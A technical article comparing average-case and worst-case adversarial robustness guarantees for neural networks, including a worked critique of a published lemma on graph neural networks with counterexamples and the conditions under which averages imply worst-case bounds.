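# Average-case and worst-case adversarial robustness of neural networks, and when one implies the other

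## What average-case and worst-case robustness guarantees say

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that they could make accurate image classifiers mislabel every picture they tried by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples.

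They found these changes by optimisation, and random changes do far less harm. One of their networks, a small one for reading handwritten digits, got every digit wrong after optimised changes that averaged 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. Average-case robustness concerns how often a random small change causes an error, while worst-case robustness concerns whether any change of that size does.

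Average-case and worst-case robustness both need a limit on the size of the change to an input. This limit, the perturbation budget ε, depends on a metric, which is a rule for measuring the distance between two inputs. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Brightening all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Brightening one pixel by 1 gives a distance of 1 under both metrics.

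All the inputs within the budget of an input x make up its neighbourhood:

B(x) = { x′ : distance(x, x′) ≤ ε }

This is a round ball under ℓ2 and a box under ℓ∞, though people call the box a ball too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tied the size of ε to the precision of the sensor. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. Many later papers use a larger ε, and the choice is partly convention.

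Gradient-based attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), are commonly used in this field. PGD starts at a point in the neighbourhood, computes which small change to the input would raise the network's error fastest, makes that change, and moves the result back inside the neighbourhood if it has left. It repeats this many times, often from several random starting points, and succeeds if it ends on an input that the network gets wrong.

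Adversarial training runs such an attack during training and updates the network on the perturbed inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write this as a min-max problem, in which the attack searches for the perturbation that maximizes the loss and training adjusts the weights to minimize that maximum loss.

A formal verifier takes a network, a neighbourhood and a property such as "the label stays the same", and tries to prove or disprove mathematically that the property holds at every point in the neighbourhood. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time or its method cannot decide the case.

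### Three ways to count failures

Write f(x) for the network's output on x. The output change is the distance between the outputs on the perturbed and the original input:

c(x, x′) = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

A perturbation is a failure if the output change c(x, x′) exceeds an output threshold σ. Changes of label are a special case. If f returns a vector with a 1 in the position of the chosen label and 0 everywhere else, the outputs for two different labels are √2 apart in ℓ2 distance, so with σ = 1 every change of label is a failure.

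Papers define failure differently. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, list three common definitions: the predicted label changes, it differs from the correct label of the original input, or it differs from the correct label of the perturbed input. They point out that under the first definition, a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere counts as perfectly robust. The output change belongs with this first definition. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use the second definition and count a failure when a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one.

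Now draw x′ at random from the neighbourhood of x, uniformly unless there is a reason to prefer another distribution. The probability of a failure is the local failure rate of x:

q(x) = P[ c(x, x′) > σ ]

Much of the literature reports the complement of the local failure rate. For instance, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) uses "probabilistic robustness" for the probability that the label stays the same, so a score of 0.999 there corresponds to a local failure rate of 0.001 here.

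Averaging the local failure rate over inputs x drawn from the data gives the expected vulnerability:

A = E[ q(x) ]

In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks* (2024), Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues define expected vulnerability for networks that process graphs, using a distance that combines changes to the graph's edges and to the data attached to its nodes. They call a network robust with bound γ when its expected vulnerability is at most γ. A proved bound on expected vulnerability is an average-case guarantee.

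Worst-case vulnerability is the share of inputs whose neighbourhood contains at least one failure:

W = P[ some x′ in B(x) has c(x, x′) > σ ]

Between the two lies a version with a tolerance ρ, which Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use as a goal for training. An input still counts as robust if its local failure rate is at most ρ, and the quantity of interest is the share of inputs that miss this mark:

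T(ρ) = P[ q(x) > ρ ]

A made-up data set of five inputs shows how far apart these numbers can be.

| Input | Local failure rate q(x) | Any failure in the neighbourhood? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0.001 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | yes |
| 5 | 0.180 | yes |

The failure rates add up to 0.2, so the expected vulnerability is A = 0.2/5 = 4%. Three of the five neighbourhoods contain a failure, so W = 60%. Only inputs 4 and 5 have failure rates above the tolerance ρ = 0.01, so T(0.01) = 40%. One could truthfully report any of these three figures for the same network and budget.

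Which figure matters depends on where the perturbations come from. The designer of a camera for a self-driving car has to deal with sensor noise, which is not chosen to cause errors. Wang and colleagues argue that such a designer usually cannot rule out every bad input and does not need to, because a low enough probability of meeting one is sufficient. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) addresses the same kind of problem for networks that predict numbers, using a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on the prediction error for a given amount of input noise.

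A good worst-case figure can mislead a designer. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that reads medical scans. It resists every perturbation on 80% of scans, but random noise from the equipment often fools it on the other 20%. If "often" means half the time, its expected vulnerability is 10%. A second network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall has an expected vulnerability of 5% and would misdiagnose fewer patients, even if almost every scan has some perturbation that fools it.

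A malware detector is different because an opponent chooses its input. Input 3 in the table fails on only one perturbation in a thousand, but an opponent who can compute gradients can search for one that works instead of drawing perturbations at random. The relevant figure for someone running the detector is therefore the 60%. An opponent who can only guess, but can guess repeatedly, falls between the two cases. After 1,000 independent tries against input 3, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

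### Failures that have probability zero

Worst-case vulnerability depends on the supremum of the output change over the neighbourhood, which is the smallest number that the change never exceeds there. An input counts towards W exactly when its supremum is above σ. The probabilities of random draws do not determine the supremum, because a nonempty set of points can have probability zero. They determine the essential supremum, which ignores sets of probability zero and is the smallest u for which P[ c(x, x′) > u ] = 0.

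The rational numbers are the usual illustration. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is rational with probability zero, even though there are rationals arbitrarily close to every point. A function that equals 1 on the rationals and 0 elsewhere therefore has supremum 1 and essential supremum 0. Szegedy and colleagues made the same comparison when they suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every test image.

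Suppose that input 2 in the table has a single bad point, where a wrong label's score ties with the right label's, and that the wrong label's score is lower everywhere around it. Zhang and colleagues count a tie as a failure, so the worst-case vulnerability rises from 60% to 80%. The expected vulnerability stays at 4%, and T(ρ) is unchanged for every ρ, including ρ = 0, because the local failure rate of input 2 is still zero. In general, T(0) is the share of inputs whose essential supremum exceeds σ, and W is the share whose supremum exceeds σ. Robey and colleagues describe the essential supremum as a weaker adversary for this reason.

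How much this matters in practice is debatable. A computer stores only finitely many images, so every image in a neighbourhood can have positive probability, in which case the supremum and the essential supremum agree. But if each pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image can go up one grey level, go down one or stay the same, there are 3^784 possible images, or roughly 10^374. A uniform draw picks any particular image with probability about 10^−374, so no feasible amount of sampling is likely to find it.

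### Proved bounds and measured figures

A guarantee is a proved upper bound on the true value of A or W, whereas a measurement is a value observed on the perturbations someone tried. Both average-case and worst-case robustness can be proved or measured. *PROVEN* (2018), for example, uses the bounds that worst-case verifiers compute to prove a limit on how likely random noise is to change the label at a given input. Accepting a 99.99% guarantee instead of certainty improved the certificates by up to around 75% over those of CROWN, a worst-case method.

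A successful attack shows that the network is vulnerable at that input, so the share of inputs that an attack breaks is a lower bound on the worst-case vulnerability of the inputs tested. A failed attack shows very little because, as Mądry and colleagues concede, one can never be certain that an attack has found the most damaging example. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that the attack was getting close to the maximum loss, but they note that it does not exclude an isolated point with a much higher loss.

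A verifier can put an upper bound on worst-case vulnerability by proving inputs safe. Suppose an attack breaks 30 of 100 test inputs, a verifier proves 55 others safe, and the remaining 15 are unresolved. The worst-case vulnerability on these inputs is then between 30% and 45%. The field considers a false proof much worse than no proof. In the 2026 round of the annual competition for verifiers, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

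A correct proof holds only under its assumptions. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas the network runs on hardware that rounds. The software version or the order of additions can therefore change whether an input very close to the boundary of a property counts as a failure. The organisers fixed one reference version of the software to make the results repeatable, but acknowledge that this does not settle borderline cases in general.

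### What follows from what

One relation between the average case and the worst case always holds: expected vulnerability is at most worst-case vulnerability. To prove it, take any single input x. If its neighbourhood contains no failure, a random draw cannot hit one, and q(x) = 0. If its neighbourhood does contain a failure, q(x) is still a probability and so at most 1. Let w(x) be 1 when there is a failure in the neighbourhood and 0 when there is none. In both cases q(x) ≤ w(x), and averaging both sides over the inputs gives

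A = E[ q(x) ] ≤ E[ w(x) ] = W

The argument holds only if σ is the same on both sides and the random perturbations stay inside the neighbourhood. Gaussian noise violates the second condition because some draws fall outside any finite budget, and a network can fail on those draws even if it makes no errors inside the neighbourhood.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, prove the same ordering. They also let the noise distribution vary and look for the one that hurts the network most. If every distribution is allowed, including one that puts all its probability on a single point, the average under the most harmful distribution equals the worst case, because an opponent's choice of input is in effect noise concentrated on that input.

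The tolerance version T(ρ) is also at most W, because an input with q(x) > ρ must have at least one failure. It can be larger or smaller than A. In the table, the expected vulnerability A is 4%, while T(0.01) is 40% and T(0.2) is zero. At ρ = 0, the order is always A ≤ T(0) ≤ W.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the loss version of this ordering when they observed that adversarial training minimises an upper bound on the expected cost under uniform noise. Training on the noise itself did not make their network robust to adversarial examples. It still misclassified 90.4% of them, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% for an adversarially trained one.

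Some information does flow from the average back to single inputs, and Markov's inequality measures how much. Suppose the expected vulnerability is γ, and consider only the inputs whose local failure rate is above ρ, for some ρ greater than zero. They make up a share T(ρ) of all inputs, and each of them contributes more than ρ to the average. The other inputs contribute at least zero. So γ ≥ ρ × T(ρ), and dividing by ρ gives

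T(ρ) ≤ γ/ρ

With γ = 4% and ρ = 0.1, at most 40% of inputs can have a local failure rate above 0.1. The true share in the table is 20%. No tighter bound holds without further assumptions, because a network can come arbitrarily close to this one by failing on just over 10% of perturbations around just under 40% of inputs, and nowhere else.

A guarantee about nearly every input requires a very small γ. To conclude that at most 1% of inputs have a local failure rate above 1%, we need γ ≤ 0.0001. To conclude that none of 10,000 test images does, we need γ to be at most 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, because a single image with a failure rate above 1% would add more than that to the average. As ρ shrinks towards zero with γ fixed, the bound γ/ρ grows past 1, so Markov's inequality gives no limit on W. Abbahaddou and colleagues nevertheless state, as a lemma with a proof, that expected robustness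 with bound γ implies worst-case robustness with the same γ.

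## A published proof that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness, checked

Abbahaddou and colleagues presented the lemma in a paper on graph neural networks at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. The lemma's definitions are hard to read without knowing what a graph neural network does, although its weak point is unrelated to graphs.

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In Cora, a standard test data set, the nodes are 2,708 research papers and the edges are citations. Each node has a list of numbers called features, and each paper in Cora has 1,433. A graph neural network takes the edges and features as input and predicts either a label for every node, such as the topic of each paper, or a single label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

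*Theoretically Upper-Bounding the Expected Adversarial Robustness of GNNs* (Abbahaddou and Ennadir, 2024), a set of slides about the paper, shows a small graph in which node 2 has edges to nodes 1, 4 and 7. One layer of the network scales down the features of these three neighbours according to how many neighbours each node has, then adds them to a scaled copy of node 2's own features. It multiplies the sum by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The layer does the same for every other node. After three layers, the output for node 2 depends on nodes up to three edges away, so an attacker can change the prediction for a node without altering the node itself.

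### The distance, the definition and the lemma

An attacker can change the edges of a graph, its features, or both. Abbahaddou and colleagues therefore use a distance that adds up the two kinds of change. Let M be the table that has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, let X be the table of features with one row per node, and let M̃ and X̃ be the same tables after the attack. The distance is

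d = min over Π of ( α‖M − ΠM̃Πᵀ‖ + β‖X − ΠX̃‖ )

Here Π renumbers the nodes. The numbering of a molecule's atoms is arbitrary, and with the minimum taken over all renumberings, two differently numbered copies of the same molecule have distance zero. The size ‖·‖ of a table is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

The weights α and β set how much each kind of change contributes to the distance. Adding one edge contributes α, and changing one feature of one node by 0.3 contributes at most 0.3β. With α = 0 and β = 1, the distance measures only the features, so the neighbourhood includes graphs with any edges. In practice, this is avoided by holding the edges fixed when sampling changes to the features.

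The neighbourhood B of a graph contains everything at a distance of less than ε. Equation 2 of the paper defines the expected vulnerability of a network f:

Adv = P[ (G̃, X̃) ∈ B : ‖f(G̃, X̃) − f(G, X)‖ > σ ]

This notation is ambiguous because the subscript on P gives a distribution for the original graph (G, X) but none for the perturbed graph (G̃, X̃). Adv could therefore mean either the worst-case vulnerability W or the expected vulnerability A.

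The paper's explanation of how to estimate Adv shows that Adv is A. It rewrites equation 2 as the average of a quantity that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with the original graph coming from the data and the perturbed graph drawn uniformly from its neighbourhood.

Under Definition 3.1, f is ((d, ε), (d_Y, γ))-robust if Adv ≤ γ, where d_Y is the distance between outputs. Adv also depends on the threshold σ, but this label does not include σ, so two networks can have the same label for very different thresholds.

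Lemma 3.2 then states that if f is ((d, ε), (d_Y, γ))-robust, it is also ((d, ε), (d_Y, γ))-"worst-case" robust. The quotation marks are in the original paper, which does not define "worst-case" robust separately, so its meaning has to come from the proof in the appendix. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025), a doctoral thesis defended in July 2025 and posted online in February 2026, repeats the lemma and the proof.

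### The proof, line by line

The proof begins with a set that the authors call the set of "worst-case" adversarial attacks within the budget. To keep W free for worst-case vulnerability, call this set S:

S = { perturbed graphs with d ≤ ε }

As written, the definition of S only restricts the distance and does not involve f, σ or a maximum. S is therefore the whole neighbourhood together with its boundary, and it contains harmless perturbations as well as damaging ones. It was presumably meant to contain only the perturbations that do the most damage.

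Next, they define the vulnerability of f on this set by replacing B with S in equation 2:

Adv on S = P[ (G̃, X̃) ∈ S : ‖f(G̃, X̃) − f(G, X)‖ > σ ]

They then state that S lies inside B "by definition". As the sets are written, B lies inside S, because B requires a distance below ε while S also allows a distance of exactly ε. For features that vary continuously, this doesn't change the probabilities, because a uniform draw lands exactly on the boundary with probability zero.

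The mismatch in inequality signs can make a large difference for edges. Suppose that α = 1, ε = 1 and the features stay fixed. Adding or removing one edge gives a distance of exactly 1, and only renumbering the nodes gives less. B therefore contains only the original graph and renumbered copies of it, while S also contains every graph that differs by one edge. A network can have many failures in S even if it has none in B. Using the same inequality sign in both definitions would fix this.

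The main step of the proof is the inequality

P[ (G̃, X̃) ∈ S and it is a failure ] ≤ P[ (G̃, X̃) ∈ B and it is a failure ] = Adv

For this step, the colon in equation 2 has to mean "and". If S lies inside B, every outcome in the event on the left is also in the event on the right, so the left event is at most as likely as the right one and the inequality is correct.

Finally, the paper assumes that Adv ≤ γ, concludes that the left side is also at most γ, and calls f "worst-case" robust. The phrase therefore means that a random perturbation has probability at most γ of both landing in S and being a failure.

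The lemma is true in this sense if S is a subset of B. The proof uses no other property of S, so the lemma would also hold if S were the set of the most harmless perturbations, or of all perturbations that increase the first feature of the first node. It limits the mass of the worst cases, meaning how often random sampling hits them, but does not rule them out. A single perturbation in a continuous neighbourhood has zero mass, however much it changes the output.

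If we instead read S literally as the whole neighbourhood, including its boundary, the two sides are equal for continuous features, and the lemma reduces to the statement that A ≤ γ implies A ≤ γ.

### A network with an expected vulnerability of 0.1% and a worst-case vulnerability of 100%

Worst-case robustness ordinarily means that no perturbation within the budget causes a failure. Abbahaddou and colleagues describe it in much the same way in the main text, where the attacker looks for a single damaging perturbation. The lemma is false under this meaning, as shown by a counterexample that is not in the paper but uses only its definitions.

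The lemma covers any function on graphs, so a graph with one node, no edges and one feature x is enough to test it. Let ε = 1 and σ = 0.5. Let f(x) = 1 if x is within 0.001 of an even whole number, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. The data consist of inputs at which f is 0, such as 3 and 3.4.

The neighbourhood of 3 runs from 2 to 4 and has length 2. Its failures lie between 2 and 2.001 and between 3.999 and 4, with a total length of 0.002. The neighbourhood of 3.4 runs from 2.4 to 4.4 and contains the whole spike around 4, which also has length 0.002. Every other input in the data has the same total length of failures in its neighbourhood, because any stretch of length 2 contains exactly 0.002 of spike. Each local failure rate is therefore 0.002/2 = 0.1%, and so is their average A. By Definition 3.1, the function is robust with γ = 0.001. But every neighbourhood contains a failure, so W = 100%.

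The sudden jumps in f are not essential. Triangular spikes with a height of 1 and a base of 0.004 exceed 0.5 over the same width of 0.002. A small network of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, can produce these spikes exactly over any finite range of inputs.

Weaker versions of the lemma, such as A ≤ γ implying W ≤ 10γ or W ≤ √γ, are also false. Making the spikes ten times narrower reduces A to 0.01% and leaves W at 100%, and narrowing them further makes A arbitrarily small without changing W. For any γ above zero, some function therefore has an expected vulnerability of γ and a worst-case vulnerability of 100%. Without further assumptions about f, A ≤ γ implies no upper bound on W below 100%.

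### Joint, conditional and existential probabilities

The lemma sounds plausible partly because three probabilities are easy to confuse. In the spike example, let S now be the set of truly worst perturbations, those that land on a spike.

The joint probability, which is the chance that a random perturbation from the neighbourhood lies in S and is a failure, is 0.1%. The conditional probability, which is the chance that a random perturbation from S is a failure, is 100%. The existential probability, which is the chance that a random input has at least one failure in its neighbourhood, is also 100%.

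| Reading of equation 2 | Value on the whole neighbourhood | Value on the spikes | Does the lemma hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.1% | 0.1% | Yes, but it limits only the mass of the worst cases |
| Conditional | 0.1% | 100% | No |
| Existential | 100% | 100% | Yes, but its premise is already a worst-case bound |

The conditional probability is the joint probability divided by P(S), so here it is 0.001/0.001 = 1. In general, if the joint probability is at most γ, the conditional probability is at most γ/P(S). This bound is useless when P(S) ≤ γ, because it is then at least 1, and sets of worst cases tend to have small probability.

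The lemma holds under the existential reading, in which equation 2 means that the neighbourhood contains a failure. But anyone applying the lemma must then first prove that W ≤ γ, so the lemma adds nothing. The paper's method of estimating Adv by random sampling would also estimate the wrong quantity.

The conditional version appears in a companion paper by the same group, *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2024). They measure the average size of the output change instead of the share of failures, and state that average robustness "inherently guarantees" worst-case robustness. To prove this, they average the output change over the worst-case examples alone and argue that this average cannot exceed the average over the whole neighbourhood, because the worst-case examples are a subset of it.

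When a subset consists of the largest values, its average is always at least as high as the overall average, so the inequality runs in the opposite direction. The three tallest pupils in a class, for example, are on average at least as tall as the class as a whole. In the spike example, the average output change is 0.001 over the neighbourhood and 1 over the spikes. The inequality would hold if the average over the subset were read as a sum weighted by the original probabilities, without dividing by the probability of the subset. But that brings back the joint reading, in which a single worst graph in a continuous neighbourhood contributes nothing to the sum.

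In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025), Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues avoid the problem by using a definition that takes the supremum of the output change over each neighbourhood before averaging over the inputs. They correctly point out that a bound on the worst graph in a neighbourhood covers all the others. In the spike example, this average of suprema is 1.

Both this paper and the companion paper call a network (ε, γ)-robust when its risk is at most γ, but one defines risk with a supremum and the other with an average. For the spike example, the same function and budget give γ = 1 with the supremum and γ = 0.001 with the average.

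### What the authors have on their side

Abbahaddou and colleagues have good reasons for measuring expected vulnerability. They note that most tests of defences cover only worst-case scenarios and leave out how varied attacks are and how likely each one is. Many defences are also heuristics aimed at particular attacks, and a new attack may get around them. Sampling from the neighbourhood doesn't require choosing an attack algorithm, and it describes the network's behaviour across the whole neighbourhood instead of at one point. They propose using the result as a "security checkpoint" alongside existing measures, which is reasonable.

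They go further and recommend this checkpoint against unknown attack distributions. A uniform average limits the damage from another distribution only if that distribution is not too different from uniform. Suppose an attacker makes no set of perturbations more than k times as likely as uniform sampling does. The network then fails on at most a fraction kγ of the attacker's perturbations. An attacker who aims only at the spikes has k = 1,000, so with γ = 0.001 the limit is 100%, and the network does fail every time.

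In the main text, they argue for the lemma on the grounds that the worst-case examples are part of the neighbourhood by definition. This is true, and because A ≤ W, a high expected vulnerability does prove a high worst-case vulnerability. But a rare failure can have almost no effect on the average. They add that adjusting σ can isolate the worst cases, but for any fixed σ the average still weights each failure by its probability.

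The lemma's failure does not invalidate the rest of the paper, because the proof of the main result, Theorem 4.1, starts from a limit on the output change under every allowed perturbation. The lemma matters most to someone who wants to draw a worst-case conclusion from only a sampled estimate of Adv.

Some of the same researchers later made a more modest claim in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025). Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues again average over the neighbourhood and explicitly distinguish this from worst-case analysis. They again argue that worst-case attacks form a subset of the neighbourhood, but conclude only that a bound on the average gives "some insights" into the worst case. This is easier to defend, although a low average alone still does not rule out a failure in any neighbourhood.

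### What happens when the budget or the metric changes

The same subset argument is a problem in Proposition A.1 of Abbahaddou and colleagues, which is meant to extend expected robustness from one metric to another. Such a result would be useful because the choice of metric is partly a convention.

The argument works for worst-case robustness. If a neighbourhood contains no failure, neither does any smaller neighbourhood inside it, whether the smaller one comes from a smaller budget or a different metric.

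An average does not have this property. Suppose a single input lies at 0 on the number line, and the only failures are the points between 0.4 and 0.5. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 1 doubles the length of the neighbourhood from 1 to 2, so the share of it that fails drops from 10% to 5%.

| Budget ε | Length of the neighbourhood | Length of the failures in it | Local failure rate | Any failure? |
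|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% | no |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.6% | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 5% | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 2.5% | yes |

As the budget grows, the failure rate rises, peaks at a budget of 0.5 and then falls. The worst-case verdict changes once, from no failure to some failure, and can never improve. Under Definition 3.1 with γ = 5%, this function is robust at a budget of 1 but not at 0.5, so someone could get a better score by allowing larger perturbations.

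The volumes of the neighbourhoods determine how far the rate can rise. If a small neighbourhood lies inside a large one and sampling is uniform in both, then

failure rate in the small one ≤ failure rate in the large one × (large volume / small volume)

The two sides are equal when all the failures lie in the small neighbourhood. This is the case in the table, where halving the budget from 1 to 0.5 doubles the rate. With m features, halving the budget divides the volume by 2^m, so with ten features the rate can grow by a factor of 1,024.

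Proposition A.1 does not account for this. It states that if a function of D features is robust with bound γ at a budget of ε in the spectral norm, it is also robust with the same γ at a budget of ε/√D in any ℓp metric with p greater than 2. The proof relies on the claim that the new neighbourhood lies inside the old one. That would be enough for worst-case robustness, or for a joint probability under one fixed distribution of perturbations. But the paper estimates Adv by sampling uniformly from whichever neighbourhood is in use, so the distribution changes with the neighbourhood.

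A case with one node and four features shows the difference. Let ε = 1 and let p grow very large, so that the new metric is in effect ℓ∞. In four dimensions, the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 4.93. The ℓ∞ box with a budget of 1/√4 = 1/2 has sides of length 1 and a volume of 1, and its corners touch the surface of the ball. If the failures fill a volume of 0.049, all inside the box, the failure rate is 1% in the ball and 4.9% in the box. According to the proposition, it should be at most 1% in both. With 100 features, the ball has about 10^30 times the volume of the corresponding box, so a bound on the average in the ball puts practically no limit on the average in the box.

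The inclusion of the new neighbourhood in the old one also fails. The proof uses a factor that depends on the number of features, D, although the vectors being compared have one entry per node. With four nodes and one feature (D = 1), the inequality requires the spectral size of any change to be no larger than its ℓp size. But raising every node's feature by 1 gives a spectral size of 2 and an ℓ4 size of only about 1.41. Replacing D with the number of nodes repairs the inclusion for the matrix norms in the proof. The two numbers differ in practice; Cora, for example, has 2,708 nodes and 1,433 features.

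For the ℓ1 metric, Proposition A.1 gives a new budget of ε/D² and a new bound of √D × γ. The proof ends with ε/D instead, and no step produces the factor √D. The same mismatch appears in Abbahaddou's thesis. For a worst-case guarantee, the mismatch would be harmless, because a result for ε/D also covers the smaller budget ε/D².

Neither version is safe for an average. With one node, four features and ε = 1, the original ball has about 1,900 times the volume of the ℓ1 neighbourhood with a budget of 1/4, and about 485,000 times the volume of the one with a budget of 1/16. If γ is small and the failures are all near the original input, the failure rate can grow by either factor, whereas a factor of √D would only double it.

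## Conditions under which the implication does hold

The lemma fails on the spike example because the spikes can be arbitrarily narrow. An average-case result carries over to the worst case if an extra assumption sets a minimum size for any region of failures, or if the average is taken over the most harmful distribution of perturbations. Four such assumptions are available, and each has a drawback.

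### Finitely many perturbations

Suppose a neighbourhood contains N perturbations and a random draw picks each with probability 1/N. If k of them are failures, the local failure rate is k/N. If this rate is below 1/N, k must be 0 because it is a whole number below 1.

If an attacker can remove up to 2 edges from a graph with 1,000 edges, there is one way to remove nothing, 1,000 ways to remove one edge and 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 ways to remove two, so N = 500,501. A local failure rate below 1/500,501, or about two in a million, therefore proves that no such removal causes a failure.

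The same reasoning works for the average over inputs. Every input with at least one failure has a local failure rate of at least 1/N, so A ≥ W/N, which gives

W ≤ N × A

With N = 500,501, an expected vulnerability of one in a hundred million limits the worst-case vulnerability to about 0.5%.

If the perturbations are not equally likely, the smallest probability replaces 1/N. For example, a sampler might choose with equal probability whether to remove zero, one or two edges, and then choose the edges. Each pair then has a probability of 1/3 × 1/499,500, or about one in 1.5 million, so the failure rate has to be below that.

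Sampling seems to be rarely, if ever, the best way to use this result. If exactly one of the 500,501 removals is a failure, about 1.5 million random draws are needed for a 95% chance of finding it. Checking every removal once takes a third of the work and is certain to find the failure. Both methods become impractical as the budget grows, since there are about 8.3 trillion ways to remove up to 5 of the 1,000 edges.

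### A failure rate of exactly zero

Neighbourhoods with continuous features contain infinitely many points, so there is no 1/N to compare the local failure rate with. A local failure rate of exactly zero still rules out every failure if the output is continuous and the sampling distribution gives positive probability to every small ball around every point in the neighbourhood. Uniform sampling meets the second condition, but a sampler that only ever changes one pixel does not.

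To prove this, suppose there is a failure x*, meaning that the output change c(x, x*) is greater than σ. Because the output is continuous, the change is also greater than σ throughout a small ball around x*. The sampler has a positive chance of drawing a point from the part of this ball inside the neighbourhood, so the local failure rate is above zero, which contradicts the assumption.

The strict inequality matters because, if an output change of exactly σ also counted as a failure, a single point could reach σ while everything around it stayed below. This happened with the tied scores in the five-input example.

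Labels jump from one value to another, but the scores that determine them are usually continuous. When they are, a wrong label that scores strictly higher than the right one at some input also does so at all sufficiently close inputs. The proof therefore covers changes of label, as long as a tie doesn't count as a change.

Random tests cannot show that the failure rate is exactly zero. A network with a local failure rate of one in a million has a 37% chance of passing a million random tests without a failure, and any longer run of clean tests is still compatible with some smaller positive rate. Webb (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, accepts that a search that finds no violation yields only a statistical estimate.

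*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a formula for what can be concluded from random samples that contain no failures. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, the output changes by no more than the largest change seen in n random draws on at least a share R of the neighbourhood. For R = 99.9%, 95% confidence requires 2,995 draws. For R = 100%, the confidence is zero however large n is.

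A proof of zero therefore has to come from analysing the network, usually with a formal verifier. According to *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Such a proof already gives the worst-case guarantee, so there is no need to derive it from an average.

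### A limit on how fast the output can change

Continuity alone allows a spike of any width. A Lipschitz constant Λ limits how steep a spike can be, and so how narrow a spike of a given height can be. It is a number for which

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ Λ × distance(a, b)

for all inputs a and b. Suppose some perturbation x* exceeds the threshold by a margin m, so that its output change is at least σ + m. Moving from x* by less than m/Λ lowers the output change by less than m, so it is still above σ. Everything within m/Λ of x* is therefore also a failure.

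Some of that ball may lie outside the neighbourhood, because x* can be right at the edge. We can avoid this by halving the radius to m/(2Λ) and moving the centre from x* towards the original input x by the same distance. There is room to do this because such a large output change requires x* to be at least (σ + m)/Λ away from x. The smaller ball lies inside both the neighbourhood and the region of failures.

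In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the dth power of its radius. Under uniform sampling, the smaller ball makes up a share (m/(2Λε))^d of the neighbourhood, so the local failure rate is at least that high. Turning this around, if

q(x) < (m/(2Λε))^d

then no perturbation changes the output by σ + m or more. Output changes between σ and σ + m remain possible, so the guarantee applies to a slightly higher threshold than the one used for sampling.

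The triangular spikes in the counterexample rise to a height of 1 over a distance of 0.002, so Λ = 500. With ε = 1, σ = 0.5 and m = 0.5, the required rate is 0.5/1,000 = 0.05%. The measured rate was 0.1%, so the condition is not met and does not rule out the spikes. A single spike centred on the edge of the neighbourhood, with half of it outside, would have a rate of exactly 0.05%.

One dimension is the easy case. The required rates fall very quickly as d grows:

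| Dimensions d | Required rate if m/(2Λε) = 1/2 | Required rate if m/(2Λε) = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 10^−10 |
| 784 (28-by-28 grey image) | 10^−236 | 10^−784 |
| 3,072 (32-by-32 colour image) | 10^−925 | 10^−3072 |

Even the values in the middle column are too optimistic. No output change can exceed Λε, so σ + m is at most Λε and m is less than Λε. The ratio m/(2Λε) is therefore always less than one half, though it can approach one half when σ is tiny.

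A better proof could not improve this bound much. In an ℓ∞ neighbourhood, a function can peak at one corner and decrease from there at the maximum allowed slope, so that it fails on exactly a fraction (m/(2Λε))^d of the neighbourhood. In an ℓ2 ball, the smallest possible fraction is somewhat larger, but it still shrinks exponentially with d.

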